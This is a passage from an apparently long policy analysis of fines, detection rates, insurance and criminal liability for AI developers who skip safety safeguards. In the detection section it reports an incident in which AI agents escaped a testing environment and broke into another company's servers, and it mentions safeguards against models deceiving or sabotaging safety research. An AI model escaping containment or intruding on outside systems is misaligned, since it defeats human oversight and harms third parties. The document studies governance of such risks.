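Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If a regulator counted ten of them, each as large as today's population, and valued every life equally, the harm would be 11 times as large. The one-in-a-million chance would then cost $902 billion, and the fine would be $3.6 trillion. Counting a thousand generations would raise the fine above $300 trillion.

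Discounting, or giving later benefits less weight, shrinks these totals. A life a century from now counts for 37% of a life today at 1% a year, the rate in Jones's model, and 5% at 3% a year. The choice of rate is partly ethical, and no test of an AI model can settle it.

Jones also tries counting one future generation the size of today's population, which raises the recommended spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With the full ten years of costs included, the recommendation would rise from zero to about 5%, so counting future people can determine whether an expensive programme is worthwhile.

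Future generations matter much less to the size of a fine. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that giving full weight to future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. This second argument seems right for the running example, where the safeguard is worth requiring even if the regulator ignores both future people and extinction.

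### Ways to set a fine despite the tail

The table applies several methods to the running example, with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction added to the 1% chance of $50 billion in damage.

| Method | Harm counted | Fine at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full expected harm | $82.5 billion | $330 billion |
| Count no outcome as worse than $1 trillion | $501 million | $2 billion |
| Use the 99.5th percentile of damage | $50 billion | $200 billion |
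| Average the worst 1% of cases | $8.25 trillion | $33 trillion |
| Give a range, with extinction between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 10,000 | $582 million to $8.2 trillion | $2.3 billion to $32.8 trillion |
| Leave extinction out and prohibit the risk | $500 million | $2 billion |

Capping the harm makes the fine predictable because disputes over the chance of extinction hardly affect it. However, under a $1 trillion cap, human extinction counts the same as 100,000 deaths, so the fine gives a developer almost no reason to reduce the risk of extinction in particular. Raising the cap makes the fine depend heavily on the disputed chance of extinction again.

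A percentile works badly for rare disasters. The 99.5th percentile is the level of damage that a release has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding. In the example this is $50 billion without the safeguard and zero with it, so the fine is set as if a 1% chance were a certainty. At the 98th percentile the damage is zero in both cases, and at the 99.95th it is $50 billion in both, so neither reflects the safeguard's benefit. A regulator could instead ignore very unlikely outcomes and average the rest, but that can leave out much of the harm. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a chance of 5% or less.

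Banks often measure risk by averaging their worst cases, a method called expected shortfall. Unlike a percentile, it accounts for the size of the worst disasters. But it gives the tail more weight, and with a fat enough tail the average is infinite. It would be a reasonable way to rank models by how dangerous they are. A fine based on it, however, would be 100 times the expected harm.

A range is the most honest way to report the estimate, but a court has to impose a single fine. The regulator could charge the bottom of the range, $2.3 billion, which is far more than the $400 million gain-based fine. A developer could hardly complain that the forecast behind that figure was alarmist, but the two sides would still argue about which forecasts were credible enough to include.

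The best option is probably to base the fine on the disasters that regulators can estimate at least roughly, and to prohibit any release that has a credible route to extinction unless the developer has blocked that route. The regulator would still have to judge the extinction risk, but only whether it was above or below a limit, as in the approval schemes discussed earlier.

The limit for extinction risk would have to be far stricter than some limits used for other dangers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, but a 10% chance of extinction means 820 million expected deaths.

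### Whether a much smaller fine would be enough

The running example mostly supports Quinn's argument that a fine far smaller than the harm can still deter. A fine slightly above $400 million, about an 800th of the $328 billion, would make the developer fit the safeguard whether the chance of extinction was one in a billion or one in ten. Quinn's figure of $1 million a person is a little low if the company pays its employees' fines. Fining 300 people $1 million each would cost the company an expected $75 million, which is less than it saves by leaving out the safeguard, but fining them a second time would be enough.

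A gain-based fine also stops some breaches that would have been worth allowing. One example is the developer whose safeguard cost $600 million and prevented $450 million of harm. But if that safeguard also removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it would prevent more than $82 billion of expected harm and be worth its cost. The greater the risk of catastrophe or extinction, the fewer developers have a good reason to break the rule, and the less it matters that a gain-based fine stops justified breaches too.

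Quinn's argument is weaker when a company has an enormous amount to gain from skipping safeguards. If doing so gave it a lead over its rivals worth $100 billion, the gain-based fine would be $400 billion, more than the fine for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A fine of $1 million a person might still deter the staff, but investors could offer them many times that amount to cover it.

Even a risk of extinction doesn't justify every safeguard. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, and a safeguard that delayed a major medical advance could lead to more deaths than that. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

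## How likely an unsafe release is to be detected

A model's release is public, but outsiders can rarely see which safeguards the developer left out or which test results it withheld. The running example has assumed a 25% chance that a regulator discovers and punishes the missing safeguard, and the fine depends heavily on that figure.

| Detection probability | Harm-based fine | Gain-based fine |
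|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $400 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $200 million |

If the regulator assumes a 25% chance of detection and the true chance is 5%, the $2 billion fine has an expected cost of $100 million, which equals what the developer saves by skipping the safeguard. Below 5%, the developer comes out ahead by skipping it. If the true chance is 50%, the expected fine is $1 billion for $500 million of harm. The developer with the $600 million safeguard would then fit it, although society would be better off if it didn't.

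### What has to come to light

Detection in this sense takes three steps. Someone has to notice the breach, the regulator has to hear of it, and the regulator then has to prove it and defend the penalty against any challenge. If the chances of these steps are 70%, 60% and 60%, the detection probability is about 25%. The chance that someone notices varies a great deal with the kind of breach.

| Breach | What outsiders can see |
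|---|---|
| Not publishing a required document | That it is missing from the website |
| Skipping a safeguard on a public model | The model's answers, if someone tries the right requests |
| Withholding bad test results | Usually nothing |
| Unsafe internal deployment | Nothing, unless the model affects someone outside |
| Not reporting an incident | Only what the victims notice |

Outsiders can test whether a public model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but they can't easily tell whether the developer also monitors accounts for signs of an attack, because monitoring happens in the background. Internal deployment is even harder for outsiders to check. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for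 sharing AI models. The public might never have heard about the incident if the agents had done the same damage to OpenAI's own systems instead of another company's.

### Estimating what nobody has caught

A regulator can count only the breaches it catches, so it can't directly measure the share it misses. Economists who study corporate fraud and price-fixing have the same problem and have found some ways around it.

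*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) treats the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Andersen, one of the five biggest American audit firms, collapsed after the 2001 scandal at its client Enron. About a fifth of large listed US companies had used Andersen. Their new auditors, along with journalists and investors betting on a fall in the companies' share prices, then had strong reasons to look for fraud.

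Suppose frauds begun before the scandal later came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, then ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three. The paper's actual estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). It ranges by type of misconduct from 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 52% for cases that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

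The assumption of equal dishonesty is well supported, since Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud from before the collapse. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at former clients is generous. If it exposed only 80% of them, the estimate falls from 33% to 26%, so 33% is best read as an upper limit. The frauds are also only alleged, because the companies settled before any final verdict, so a regulator that had to prove each case would have succeeded less often.

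Research on cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices, gives lower figures. *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) describes an older method that estimates the yearly chance of getting caught from how long known cartels lasted. If that chance is the same every year and cartels last six years on average before they are exposed, roughly one in six gets caught each year. Bryant and Eckard, who devised the method, put the rate in the United States between 1961 and 1988 at no more than 13% to 17% a year.

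Ormosi instead borrows a method that ecologists use to count animals. If they catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch 20 of the 100 again, the chance of catching any one fish is about 20%. The data cover 492 firms that the European Commission caught in 110 cartel cases up to 2005, including 94 firms it caught more than once. After allowing for firms that gave up price-fixing once caught, Ormosi finds that the yearly chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. Both methods leave out cartels that nobody catches, so these figures are upper limits too.

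Yearly detection rates for cartels are easy to misuse here because an AI model may be in use for much less time than a cartel runs. At 15% a year, a cartel has a 56% chance of being exposed within five years, but an unsafe model that its developer replaces after six months has only an 8% chance of being exposed before then. A law that made developers keep safety records for several years would give investigators longer to find the breach.

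Peru's competition authority already sets cartel fines with the gain-based formula, dividing a cartel's illegal profits by the probability of detecting it. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) traces the probabilities it has used. The authority's early decisions assumed from 30% to 100%. Guidelines in 2013 recommended 41% to 60%, a 2017 decision widened the range to between 15% and 60%, and a 2021 decree narrowed it to between 26% and 54%. Since 2017 the figure has depended on features of the case, such as how easily the authority could get evidence. Galano and García Oré found no explanation of how the authority chose these ranges. Their estimate, based on how long Peruvian cartels lasted, is 18% to 31% a year, and estimates for other places run from 10% to 23%.

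Peru's experience is encouraging because a regulator can evidently run a system like this for years on rough numbers. But lowering the estimated probability of detection from 60% to 15% quadruples a fine, and a developer facing $3.3 billion instead of $830 million would want a better justification for the estimate than Peru's authority gave.

Two differences suggest that an unsafe AI release is less likely to be detected than fraud or a cartel. Fraud costs shareholders money and cartels overcharge their customers, so both have victims with a reason to investigate, while a missing safeguard usually has no victim until something goes badly wrong. Cartel members can also confess in return for leniency, and the fear that another member will do so first makes cartels fragile. A developer that skips a safeguard on its own has no partner who could confess. However, a regulator has only about five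 frontier developers to watch, and anyone can test a public model, which makes detection more likely.

A detection probability of 10% to 35% seems a reasonable starting point for a concealed safeguard, which would put the harm-based fine between $1.4 billion and $5 billion. The example's 25% is within that range, though nobody has measured the detection rate for AI. A regulator should use a much higher figure for a missing document and probably a lower one for internal deployment.

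A law can work even when few violations are detected. In *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi used evidence from legal cartels to estimate how much harm cartels would cause without enforcement. Their best estimate is that enforcement deters about two-thirds of that harm.

### Reports, audits and outside tests

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the SEC. Access to information and the prospect of a reward each made people more likely to blow the whistle.

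The state laws require developers to report their own incidents, but a developer that skipped a safeguard without causing an incident has nothing to report. If an incident has occurred, reporting it may lead investigators to the missing safeguard. A developer that faces a 25% chance of a $2 billion fine if it stays silent will come forward only if doing so costs it less than $500 million, so a regulator that wants honest reports needs to reduce the fine substantially for developers that make them.

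*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check the disclosures. It recommends that the state get enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the system of outside evaluation. This seems right, since disclosure does little to raise the probability of detection if nobody can check it.

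Audits are one way to detect unsafe releases, but an auditor paid by the developer has a conflict of interest, as Enron's auditor did. A yearly audit may also come after the developer has replaced the model. Random inspections would work better. If a regulator thoroughly inspected a random quarter of releases, the probability of detecting an unsafe one would be close to 25% even if every other method failed, and the regulator would no longer have to guess it.

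Random inspections would also show how many breaches the other methods miss. Suppose inspectors found missing safeguards in 10% of the releases they drew, while tips and incident reports exposed them in only 2% of the rest. The other methods would be catching about one breach in five. This would be a deliberate version of the Arthur Andersen experiment, although with so few frontier releases each year, a reliable estimate would take a while.

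Outside evaluators can test a model more deeply than the public can, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, Representative Greg Casar pointed out that METR still listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. Evaluators who can investigate one known incident may learn little about undisclosed incidents.

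### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of breaking SB 53 by not following its own published safety rules. OpenAI denies it.

The February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on such models to prevent misbehavior such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to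 measure that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The September complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI promised in a new framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied, and pointed to evaluations it had published under an older framework. The Midas Project says the older framework doesn't cover loss of control.

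The September complaint looks stronger on the published facts because its main point doesn't depend on how one reads an ambiguous sentence. But the missing tiers don't prove that OpenAI failed to assess the risk internally.

Both complaints came from comparing one public document with another. A small nonprofit can do this at little cost within days of a release. But the comparison would not have revealed it if OpenAI had secretly switched off a safeguard it claimed to use. An accusation also does not count as detection until someone imposes a penalty. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

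### Whistleblowers

Employees are the people most likely to know about a concealed breach. Suppose n of them know, and each has a probability q of reporting it, whatever the others do. Each stays silent with probability 1 − q, so they all stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one of them reports is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 100 employees, the chance is 63% if q is 1% and 95% if q is 3%. Even a very loyal workforce would find it hard to keep such a secret, which is why Quinn expected each new colleague to make a dangerous project riskier for the others.

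Employees don't decide independently whether to report an unsafe release, although the formula assumes they do. They have signed the same contracts, many own shares in the company, and all may have heard the same manager explain why the safeguard wasn't needed. Each may also assume that someone else will report the release. The table shows what happens when a single cause keeps all of them from reporting.

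| How likely employees are to report | 10 people know | 100 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independently | 10% | 63% |
| 3% each, independently | 26% | 95% |
| 50% chance that all are silenced, otherwise 2% each | 9% | 43% |
| 90% chance that all are silenced, otherwise 10% each | 7% | 10% |

The average employee has a 1% chance of reporting in the first, third and fourth rows, but the chance that at least one of 100 people reports falls from 63% to 10% across those rows. A developer can also reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people. After a report, the regulator still has to prove the breach and punish it. If it did so for 40% of the breaches that employees reported, a 63% chance of a report would mean a 25% chance of detection.

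Contracts can silence all of a company's employees at once. In 2024, Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, wrote to OpenAI about clauses under which departing employees would lose all their vested equity if they criticized the company. That August, US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI about whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive.

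### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about leaks.

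The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said the reason given for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy.

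Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three researchers shared. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what it was at the end of October. But the probability of detection depends more on what the remaining employees believe. The three researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had already discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If what OpenAI said lowered each employee's chance of reporting a breach from 3% to 1%, the chance of at least one report from 100 employees would drop from 95% to 63%, even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal.

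According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees also warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees took their concern to the people they were warning about. A protected channel to the regulator would give employees one safe place to report such concerns, and the company could still punish people for passing designs to outsiders.

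### Fining the wrong developer

More complaints and tips will also mean more mistaken ones, and wrongful fines weaken deterrence, as the earlier example of a regulator that misjudged one release in ten showed. Call the chance of a fine a if the developer skips the safeguard and b if it fits it. Skipping adds (a − b) × fine to its expected payments, so the fine deters only if:

(a − b) × fine > gain from the breach

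The table applies this to the $100 million saving in the running example.

| Chance of a fine without the safeguard | Chance of a fine with it | Fine needed to deter | Expected cost to a developer that complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | $400 million | $0 |
| 25% | 5% | $500 million | $25 million |
| 25% | 15% | $1 billion | $150 million |
| 35% | 15% | $500 million | $75 million |

If the two chances are equal, no fine is large enough to deter a breach. Lowering the standard of proof can therefore backfire. Suppose a regulator that never fined compliant developers began accepting weaker evidence, moving from the first row of the table to the last. It would catch more breaches, but it would need a larger fine to deter them, and compliant developers would lose $75 million on average.

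Vague rules do similar damage. A developer that can't tell what counts as compliance may be fined whatever it does, so it has less reason to spend money on complying. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the two sides disagreed about what the framework required. Clarifying the rule is a much cheaper way to widen the gap between a and b than hiring more inspectors.

### Paying regulators to look

Some proposals would have governments license private companies to regulate AI developers, in the hope that competition would produce better tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a mathematical model to study how a government should pay these companies. They find that paying for each unsafe developer caught doesn't work.

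In the model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools. The tools cost it 1 unit and give it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe developer. Without them, it catches nobody. Developers see the regulator's choice and then decide whether to take precautions. Skipping precautions lets a developer work faster and perhaps beat its rivals to a valuable new product, but it risks a disaster. If the regulator catches an unsafe developer, that developer has to slow down.

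Under what the paper calls bounty incentives, the government pays a regulator 1.2 units for catching an unsafe developer. But developers behave safely when they see that a regulator has good tools, so a regulator that buys good tools catches nobody and loses 1 unit, while one that buys nothing breaks even. In simulations where regulators and developers copy their more successful peers, regulators stop investing in tools and developers become unsafe again.

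Under "vigilant" incentives, every regulator receives the 1.2 units in advance and must return them if it misses an unsafe developer. A regulator with good tools now keeps developers safe and earns 0.2 units, while one without them earns nothing, so investing in the tools is the better choice. In the simulations, many regulators invest, though some grow complacent once developers behave well.

This is a useful warning for anyone who plans to pay bounties to professional investigators, as Hanson would. It applies less to employees, who already know about the breach and don't have to buy tools to find it.

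The vigilant scheme depends on the government discovering the breaches that the regulator missed, and Bova and colleagues assume that it does. With a payment of 1.2 units, the government would have to discover more than five in six missed breaches to make the investment worthwhile. If it discovered only one in four, the payment would have to exceed 4 units. The government would still need to be good at detecting breaches itself. Bova and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that it must keep a strong capacity for monitoring the AI market.

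In the model, a detection rate of around 60% best matches developers' behaviour to what society wants. Above that rate, developers become cautious even where the risk is worth taking. This happens because the penalty is fixed, so a caught developer has to slow down by the same amount however likely it was to be caught. A harm-based fine avoids the problem because it shrinks as detection improves, which keeps the expected payment the same.

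## Whether developers could pay, and who pays if they cannot

A developer with $5 billion in assets can lose only $5 billion, so it treats a $10 billion fine as a $5 billion one. With a 5% chance of detection, it expects to pay $250 million, not the $500 million the regulator intended. In the running example, $250 million is still more than the $100 million the developer would save by skipping the safeguard. But if the safeguard cost $300 million, the developer would skip it, even though it would prevent $450 million of expected harm.

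*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that firms unable to pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and enter dangerous businesses they should stay out of. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million. A firm with assets A that faces a fine F with probability p expects to pay p × F if it can afford the fine and p × A if it can't.

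How much the developer in the example must own before a penalty deters it depends on what the law penalizes.

| What the developer pays for | Chance of paying without the safeguard | Full charge | Assets needed for the charge to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguard | 25% | $2 billion | $400 million |
| Missing safeguard | 5% | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Disaster, under a negligence rule | 1% | $50 billion | $10 billion |
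| Disaster, under strict liability | 1% | $50 billion | $11.1 billion |

The asset figures in the first two rows are the gain-based fines from earlier. A developer that can afford the gain-based fine will fit the safeguard even if it could not pay the harm-based one. The last two rows differ because a developer that fits the safeguard escapes a negligence claim, but under strict liability it only cuts its chance of paying from 1% to 0.1%.

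### What developers could afford

The largest developers could probably pay the $2 billion fine. In June, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as a $965 billion company, which makes the fine about 0.2% of its value. The $50 billion disaster would cost about 5% of that value, and the $330 billion fine that accounts for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost about a third.

However, a valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth, and it could collapse after a disaster. Much of a developer's cash is also already committed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.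 A $2 billion fine is only about 18 days of that revenue, but a company losing money has to pay it out of savings, loans or new investment.

A developer can also make itself harder to collect from. It could release its riskiest model through a subsidiary that owns very little. It could also borrow against its assets, which would leave less for victims because secured lenders usually collect first in a bankruptcy. Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay what its subsidiary owes, a remedy Shavell lists. When a regulator assesses a developer's ability to pay, it should therefore use the amount it could collect rather than the developer's reported valuation.

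### What insurers will cover

Insurance could cover what developers cannot pay, but insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use these exclusions; AIG secured the option but said it had no current plans to use it. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November 2026, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

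Specialist insurers cover AI, but CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

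A regulator cannot currently infer the expected harm of a release from the developer's insurance premium. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". It also cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that cover them only by default, at no extra charge.

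Even an accurate premium would reflect only the harm up to the policy's limit. A $300 million policy pays at most $300 million after the $50 billion disaster, so the fair premium for that risk is $3 million without the safeguard. A regulator that mistook this premium for the expected harm would underestimate the harm by a factor of more than 160.

Nuclear premiums are more informative. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover at a single-reactor site. If that premium covers the insurers' expected losses, they must estimate the yearly chance of a full payout at below about one in 450. We can't infer anything from the premium about damage beyond $500 million.

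Insurers don't necessarily need a long record of disasters to set a sensible price. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which was the right order of magnitude. The latest government report's estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. This precedent is encouraging, although frontier model designs change far faster than reactor designs.

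### Compulsory insurance

Developers whose insurance would most benefit society have little reason to buy it. Without the safeguard, a developer with $5 billion in assets would pay a fair premium of $500 million to cover the whole $50 billion disaster. Its own expected loss if uninsured is only $50 million, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay for damage that it could otherwise leave to the victims. A law could require it to buy the cover.

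Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains when requiring liability insurance makes people more careful. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. Reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point then saves $500 in premiums, compared with an expected saving of $100 for someone without insurance. But if the insurer can't see how careful its customers are, it can't offer the discount, and customers may take less care than they would with their own money at risk.

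Premiums alone would make the safeguard worthwhile only if a developer had at least $11.1 billion of cover for the disaster, about 37 times OpenAI's reported limit. Hanson and Extinction Bounties propose insuring the fine for a missing safeguard, which would require only $2 billion of cover.

The record of cyber insurance is a reason for caution. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that found cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of coverage than on security, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, replies that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer could likewise test a model cheaply. A developer's internal monitoring would be harder to check, so a law that required insurance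 should also let insurers inspect developers.

If no insurer offers the required cover, requiring it amounts to a ban. Developers would be tempted to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, but unless the captive buys reinsurance, it brings in little outside money and nobody independent to assess the risk. Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together. If they didn't create one, the government could require cover and make insurers supply it through a joint company. Either seems more useful than counting captives as insurance, though a mutual owned by five companies might be reluctant to act against any of them.

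### Money posted in advance

A bond avoids the need to collect from a company after its value has collapsed. The developer puts up money before the release, or pays a bank or surety company to guarantee it, and loses that money if the regulator proves a breach. Similarly, the rules in eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) let nuclear operators guarantee their share of a future accident bill with a surety bond, a letter of credit or government securities in escrow, or by showing that they could raise the cash within three months.

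Requiring firms to have enough assets to cover the worst case would shut out some that ought to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has an expected harm of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude someone who has less but is willing and able to pay the $100,000. Shavell later proved, in a model where the state can't observe how much care firms take, that the best asset requirement is always smaller than the possible harm.

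For the developer in the example, a bond slightly above $400 million would be enough if the chance of detection is 25%. If money in escrow earns 4% a year and the developer's investors expect 10%, that bond costs about $24 million a year. A bond for the full $2 billion fine would cost $120 million a year, more than the safeguard itself. The smaller bond seems the better rule when the regulator is sure about the safeguard. The regulator would have to hold it until inspectors had a fair chance to find the breach, which could be well after the developer replaced the model.

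### Sharing the bill

The Price-Anderson Act makes the whole American nuclear industry pay for a large accident at any one plant. According to the NRC, the owner's insurance pays the first $500 million. After that, every operator contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the pool. The insurance and a possible 5% surcharge on these contributions bring the total to just over $16 billion.

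Operators pay the contributions only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress would have to approve any payment beyond the limit, and the Act doesn't say where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The largest test so far was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within their first layer of cover.

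To raise the same $15 billion, five frontier developers would have to promise $3 billion each. The victims of a $50 billion disaster would be much better off with that pool than without it, but it would cover less than a third of the damage. It would also be a weak deterrent, because a developer that could lose no more than $3 billion would expect the safeguard to save it only $27 million.

CSIS doubts that the scheme would transfer neatly to AI, because a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, making claims harder to sort out. The spread of losses is less of a problem for collecting the money, since there are even fewer frontier developers than reactors, and they are easier to identify.

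*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the responsible developer pay all it can and that its rivals cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. But if a disaster caused $50 billion in damage and five developers had $5 billion each, together they could pay only $25 billion.

The arrangement also gives rivals a reason to care about one another's safeguards. If one developer adopts the safeguard, its own expected payment falls by $45 million, which is less than the $100 million cost. But the expected payment of each of the other four also falls by $45 million, so they would gain by covering the remaining $55 million between them. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that developers could make such agreements.

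That works only if rivals can find out who lacks the safeguard, and developers guard their secrets closely. Friedman's suggested measures of riskiness, such as computing power and revenue, also reflect a company's size more than its precautions, so a careful large developer could owe more than a reckless small one. A formula that gave credit for independently verified safeguards would be better.

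Friedman considers letting rivals pay sooner if the responsible company is worth saving, for example because it is close to a safety breakthrough. This would be a mistake without some other penalty. If the developer's own payment stopped at $1 billion, the safeguard would reduce its expected payments by only $9 million.

Taxpayers may end up as the final insurer whatever the law requires. Trout notes that after the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, they cut back terrorism cover so sharply that the government had to step in. CSIS wants a similar federal backstop prepared for catastrophic AI losses. If Congress creates one, it should charge developers for the protection in advance, and charge more to those without safeguards.

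### Penalties on executives and criminal liability

Fining the company may not deter a manager who expects a bonus for releasing on time and plans to leave before any investigation ends. If the bonus is $5 million and the chance of detection is 25%, taking the bonus back costs the manager only $1.25 million on average, so the manager still gains by skipping a safeguard to meet the deadline. A $20 million personal fine would cancel the expected gain, but the manager may not have that much money, and the company could quietly reimburse a manager who does.

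Prison deters people who can't pay, and a company can't serve the sentence for them. American law sometimes holds senior officers criminally liable for offences they didn't commit themselves. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of executives for what their employees had done. An officer could escape conviction by showing that they had been powerless to prevent the offence. Slabe helped to introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, under which an officer whose negligence causes a death can face up to 25 years in prison.

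Slabe proposes a new corporate offence for AI. Prosecutors would have to show that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe bases this on a British law against failing to prevent fraud, and argues that the burden of proof belongs with the company because it has the evidence. As well as fining a convicted company, a court could order it to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision.

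The reversed burden is a sensible response to AI companies' secrecy. But the offence requires harm, so a developer that skipped the safeguard in the example would have a 99% chance of never being charged over the disaster. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the threat will change industry practice. That would be more likely if developers also faced a civil fine for the missing safeguard. Prison is best reserved for executives who knowingly lied or ordered a breach, because nobody should be jailed for an honest disagreement about a 1% risk.

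Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its prospects are uncertain because Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

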